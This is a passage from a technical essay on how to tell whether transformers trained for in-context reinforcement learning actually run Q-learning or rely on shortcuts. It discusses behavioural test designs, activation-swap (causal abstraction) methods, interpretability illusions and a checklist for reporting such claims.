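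| Left and right change places, as do up and down | Mirror image of its route | Far corner | Far corner | No prediction | Reaches g slowly |
| The goal lies in an outer ring without training goals | No change | Does not return | Returns | Does not return | Returns |
| The goal pays only after the agent visits an unrewarded key | No change | Straight to the goal | Straight to the goal | No prediction | Key, then goal |

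"No prediction" means that the record has probability zero under the Bayesian agent's prior. A trained network will still output an action in such a case, but that action can't be evidence for or against strict Bayesian inference.

Shuffling the rewards at random among the steps of a record makes the same square give a reward on one visit and not on the next, which never happens in training. A cleaner test moves every reward from visits to g to visits to h, so that the rewards fit a room whose goal is h. An agent that still walks to g is copying the movements in its record, as the expert-distilled agent seems to do. The other four agents go to h, which rules out only explanations of their behavior that don't involve reward.

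Moving the goal from g to h is also a weaker test than it seems. The Q-learner has no negative rewards to learn from, so its estimates around g shrink towards zero but stay positive. Untried moves have an estimate of exactly zero, so the Q-learner never prefers them and gets away from g only through its occasional random moves. The shortcut agent, meanwhile, starts to search again after four failed episodes, because the last success has dropped out of its context. An experimenter who saw it find h in the sixth episode might wrongly conclude that it had learned from its failures. Repeating the test with a context of eight episodes would help, because the last success would then take twice as long to drop out.

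Giving the old goal a negative reward fixes the first problem. The Q-learner's estimates around g can now fall below zero, and untried moves then have higher estimates. If the agent leaves while its last success at g is still in the context, the simple shortcut can't explain why. A slightly richer shortcut could, such as "avoid any square where the latest reward was negative".

Random payouts can separate that rule from one that keeps a running estimate. In the two rows with unequal payouts, the experimenter supplies a record of ten steps on each square, in which the last step on the second square always pays. The shortcut agent goes to whichever square paid most recently, the task-recognising agent goes to whichever paid first, and the Q-learner goes to g in both orders. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no bootstrapping, the Q-learner's estimate is at least 0.46 for g and at most 0.19 for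 h, regardless of the order of wins within each set of ten. A rule that counts wins would also choose g, so choosing g in both orders is evidence for averaging or counting over recency, but not for Q-learning in particular.

Making rewards random on every square tests whether the agent matches the skill that its record seems to show. No square is better than another, so the score is meaningless, but the agent's movements are still worth recording. If it walks more directly as rewards accumulate, it is probably matching that apparent skill, as the refined version of Marks's rule predicts.

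Swapping left with right and up with down makes even a failure informative. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right of the start and two up. An agent that has learned the goal's location but still relies on the old moves presses "right" and "up", goes left and down, and ends in the bottom-left corner. An agent that is simply lost wanders. A Q-learner without built-in knowledge of the moves can learn their new effects from experience, because its learning doesn't depend on what the moves are called.

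### Failures that unfamiliar input could explain

If the experimenter enlarges the room only after training, the network receives coordinates that it has never processed, and it may fail for that reason alone. A better design trains the network in a 13 by 13 room but places every training goal in the central 9 by 9 squares, so the network encounters the outer squares during training but never finds a goal there. If it then returns to a reward in the outer squares at test time, that is evidence against task recognition and against a strict Bayesian prior over the central squares. This test doesn't separate the shortcut from Q-learning, since both agents would return.

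The key test has two such problems. First, the Q-learner needs to observe whether it has the key, because otherwise the same square looks identical before and after it gets the key. Adding that information only at test time would give the model another unfamiliar input, so the training rooms should include a key that does nothing. Second, the context may be too short. If the key is four steps from the start and the goal is six steps further, a Q-learner that makes one forward pass through each new episode needs ten successes before any value reaches the start. Ten episodes take 200 steps, but the context holds only 80. We would then learn nothing about Q-learning from a failure, although a success would be impressive. The key must also earn no reward, because otherwise the model could solve the task by going to the first reward and then to the second.

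Other unfamiliar inputs need a control in which the agent has nothing to learn. Before giving the old goal a negative reward, an experimenter could assign a reward of −1 to a square away from the goal and show the agent a record that includes this reward. If the agent no longer walks to a goal it has already found, the negative number itself disrupts the network, and the main test can't be interpreted. Likewise, occasionally withholding the reward at a goal that stays in place would show whether the network tolerates missing rewards at all.

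Experimenters can sometimes avoid unfamiliar input by choosing starting states carefully, as Fang and Rajan did in their tree mazes. They gave their transformer and a tabular Q-learner the same 800 steps of exploration, then grouped the starting states by when they had appeared in those steps. The Q-learner did about as well as the transformer from states visited before a reward, but worse from states visited only after the last reward, because no value had propagated back to them. The transformer apparently could reverse a move it had seen. The maze stayed the same, and the comparison gives more direct evidence than total return does that the transformer was not using ordinary Q-learning.

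### Swapping activations between two contexts

Behavioural tests can't separate methods that make the same choices on every tested input. To test the internal steps, researchers need to predict what will happen when they change one of them.

Causal abstraction is a formal way to make that prediction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the version that researchers now commonly use. It has four steps:

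1. Write the proposed algorithm as a causal model, a graph in which each variable depends on earlier ones.
2. Map each variable to some part of the network's activations.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and insert the part that represents one variable from the second run into the first.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check that both give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that pass the last step. Gibson and colleagues made this kind of swap when they exchanged task vectors, with the name of a Markov chain as the variable.

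We know what every activation does in Wang and colleagues' network, so we can use it as a worked example. The task uses the earlier cycle of two states, A and B (discount factor 0.5, step size 1, one transition of each kind). Leaving A gives a reward of 0. Leaving B gives a reward of 1 in the first context and 2 in the second, and the contexts are otherwise identical. A two-layer network has to estimate the value of B.

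In the textbook algorithm, the first update produces an estimate for B, and the second adds half of the TD error for leaving B. In the first context, the estimate after one update is 0.5 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the final estimate is 0.75. In the second context, the first estimate is 1 and the error is 1, so the final estimate is 1.5. The network stores the estimate (with its sign flipped) in the query column and the error in the column for the transition out of B, so researchers can swap either one after the first layer.

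| Inserted into the first context | Textbook TD predicts | The network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The TD error | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The estimate | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Swapping the error alone gives 1.00, which neither context produces by itself. This is better evidence than an output that merely moves towards the second context, because many kinds of interference could cause that.

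The third row is a mismatch even though this network performs TD exactly, so a researcher who trusted the obvious mapping would wrongly conclude that it doesn't. In the textbook algorithm, raising the estimate to 1 lowers the next error to 1 − 1 = 0, so the final estimate is 1.00. In the network, the error has its own column and doesn't depend on the query column, so it stays at 0.5 and adds another 0.25 to the estimate.

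Researchers can repair this by changing the causal model so that the running estimate and the errors are separate variables that the algorithm updates side by side. They can also change the mapping, so that they replace the estimate while keeping the sum of the estimate and the error fixed. This sum is the TD target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and it equals 1 in the first context. The error then becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the network outputs 1.00, which matches the textbook result. This means the variable was present in the network as a combination of two activations.

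Researchers rarely know the right combination in advance, so they search for it. In Sutter and colleagues' notation, an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, rewrites the activations h as new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The swap is

h_new = φ⁻¹(the variable's coordinates from φ(h₂), all others from φ(h₁)).

Distributed alignment search adjusts φ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Usually φ is linear, which assumes that the network represents each variable along fixed directions.

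### Is it a value, a reward or a move?

An agent that outputs only actions needs more than one pair of contexts, because several different variables could flip the same choice.

Suppose an agent at a crossroads S can enter room A or room B, and entering either gives a reward of 0. Leaving B gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Leaving A gives a reward of 1 and leads to room C, and leaving C gives a reward of 2 in the first context and 6 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.5, A is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 in the first context and 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 in the second. A value-based agent therefore chooses B in the first context and A in the second.

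Now researchers insert the supposed value of A from the second context into the first, and the agent switches to A. That fits a value estimate, but the inserted activations could instead contain the reward of 6 or the instruction "at S, choose A". Two further swaps distinguish these possibilities. In one, leaving B gives a reward of 5 instead of 3 in the first context. In the other, the agent stands at a different crossroads T, where it can enter C or a room D that gives a reward of 4.

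| What the inserted activations contain | At S, B pays 3 | At S, B pays 5 | At T, D pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of A | A | B | D |
| The reward for leaving C | A | B | C |
| The instruction to choose A | A | A | D |
| Nothing that the network uses | B | B | D |

Only the first row is consistent with a value estimate for A. The reward also changes the choice at T, because C itself becomes worth 6. The instruction determines the choice even when B is the better option.

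This design would have been useful for Llama, where a reward signal and a TD error could both explain why switching off a feature did damage. For mazes, Fang and Rajan's results suggest first checking whether there is enough of a value signal to swap. In their trees, probes could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward, so value could hardly have guided an agent that started further away.

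A failed swap is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, or later layers may recompute the variable from the record and overwrite the inserted value.

### Swaps that succeed through an unused pathway

A successful swap can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units. The network receives a number x, sets the units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes from the third unit. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is zero on every real input.

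Suppose x is 2 in one context and 6 in another, giving hidden units of (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Researchers swap the activations along the direction halfway between the first and second units. This changes (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if they had replaced the value, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The swap picked up the difference between the contexts from the first unit and changed the output through the second, a route the network never uses.

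Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences that mention two names and then repeat one, where the model should continue with the other name. They searched one layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names. Swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping the whole layer slightly increased the preference. Even when they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, there was a direction with a similar, in fact stronger, effect.

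For contrast, the researchers also searched the residual stream, which all information at that position must pass through. Swapping along the direction they found reduced the preference by 140.7% on average, which reversed it. The effect was similar when they removed the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads don't read (127.5%) or swapped the entire vector (123.6%). They recommend searching at such bottlenecks and checking the result with evidence other than the final output.

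Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded part of the first point, since rotating the coordinates of their three-unit network makes the "illusory" direction take over the role of the genuine one. They also allow that the layer in GPT-2 might contain two real signals that normally cancel, though they consider this unlikely.

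A reinforcement-learning study doesn't have to settle this dispute, which is partly over what makes an explanation true. If swapping along one direction changes the agent's choice but swapping the whole layer does not, the researchers have shown that they can control the network through that layer, but not yet that the network normally computes values there.

### Several algorithms for one network

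Even without an unused pathway, the same network may pass the causal test for more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that had learned simple Boolean (true-or-false) functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal test, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

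Listing every possible explanation is harder for a large transformer, so nobody knows how often more than one fits. Richer tasks provide more ways to tell algorithms apart, but larger networks also have more places where a match could occur. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would narrow the choice but might still leave more than one explanation.

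For reinforcement learning, some of this ambiguity is harmless, as with the bandit update that fits both Bayesian inference and Q-learning. It is a problem when the descriptions agree on everything tested but differ in new situations, as "return to the latest reward" and Q-learning do. Researchers then need another test rather than a better argument for one of the names.

### Maps that can fit almost anything

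A more general problem is that if φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task can match any network that solves it. Sutter and colleagues prove this under fairly mild assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input. They also assume that the possible inputs form a countable set, that every layer can in principle produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

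The rough reason is that if the activations still contain the whole input, φ can recover it, compute any variable the algorithm needs, and store that variable in a convenient coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to activations that produce the desired output. All the algorithm's computation then takes place in the map. Unlike a strong probe, the map can also write its result back into the network.

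Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. On the task with the two names, they trained nonlinear maps for language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and the maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The maps also reached over 80% for a simpler network with random weights, on the task of judging whether two pairs of vectors both match or both differ. The problem would be at least as serious for an in-context agent, because its activations may contain the entire record of rewards, and a powerful enough map could run Q-learning on that record by itself.

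Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it from limited data. Their map failed on test sentences whose names differed from those in the training sentences. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy that roughly followed the model's own ability as it trained. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded that ability, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps here but say they can't formally justify the preference. They advise researchers to decide case by case whether to assume a variable is linear.

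No single safeguard is enough. Testing on new names exposed Sutter and colleagues' overfitted maps, but it would have missed Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction, which worked on new names and new sentence templates. That direction was linear, so restricting φ to linear maps would not have excluded it either, but swapping the whole layer exposed it.

For in-context reinforcement learning, the expert-distilled agent is an unusually good control because it shares the Algorithm Distillation agent's architecture and environment but doesn't learn from reward. Researchers could use the same kind of map to search for Q-values in both agents and in a third network with random weights. If swaps work equally well in all three, they work because of what the map learned, not what the agent learned. The tests should also use new goals or new transitions, since a map that had memorised the training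 tasks could still pass on new runs of them.

### What to report before naming an algorithm

A paper that says its transformer has learned Q-learning should give readers enough information to check the name against its rivals:

- Does the claim concern the network's choices, its internal steps, or its ability to handle new kinds of task?
- What exactly is the algorithm, including its learning rate, starting values and exploration rule? How well does the best rival fit when it has as many adjustable settings?
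- How many distinct tasks did training include, and what changed in the test tasks? Scores should start with the first episode and appear task by task, with some single runs beside the averages.
- What did each explanation predict before the experiment, and how did the network handle equally unfamiliar inputs that required no learning?
- Which activations represent each variable? How many layers and what kinds of map did the researchers try before they found them, and does the final map work on new tasks?
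- What happens when the researchers swap the whole component, or remove the part of a direction that can't affect the output? Do the same swaps work in a random network, or in one that doesn't learn from reward?
- In how many independently trained networks does the mechanism appear?
- Which other algorithms pass all the same tests, and on what input would they first differ?

Most of the studies in the opening table answer some of these questions. Tests with shuffled rewards and first-episode scores are easy to add because they need no new training, whereas the outer-ring and key tests need agents trained for the purpose. A paper without the internal tests can still describe behaviour precisely. For example, it might report that a Dark Room agent returns to the latest rewarded square, even when another square has given rewards more often, and that it walks into the far corner when its moves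 are swapped.
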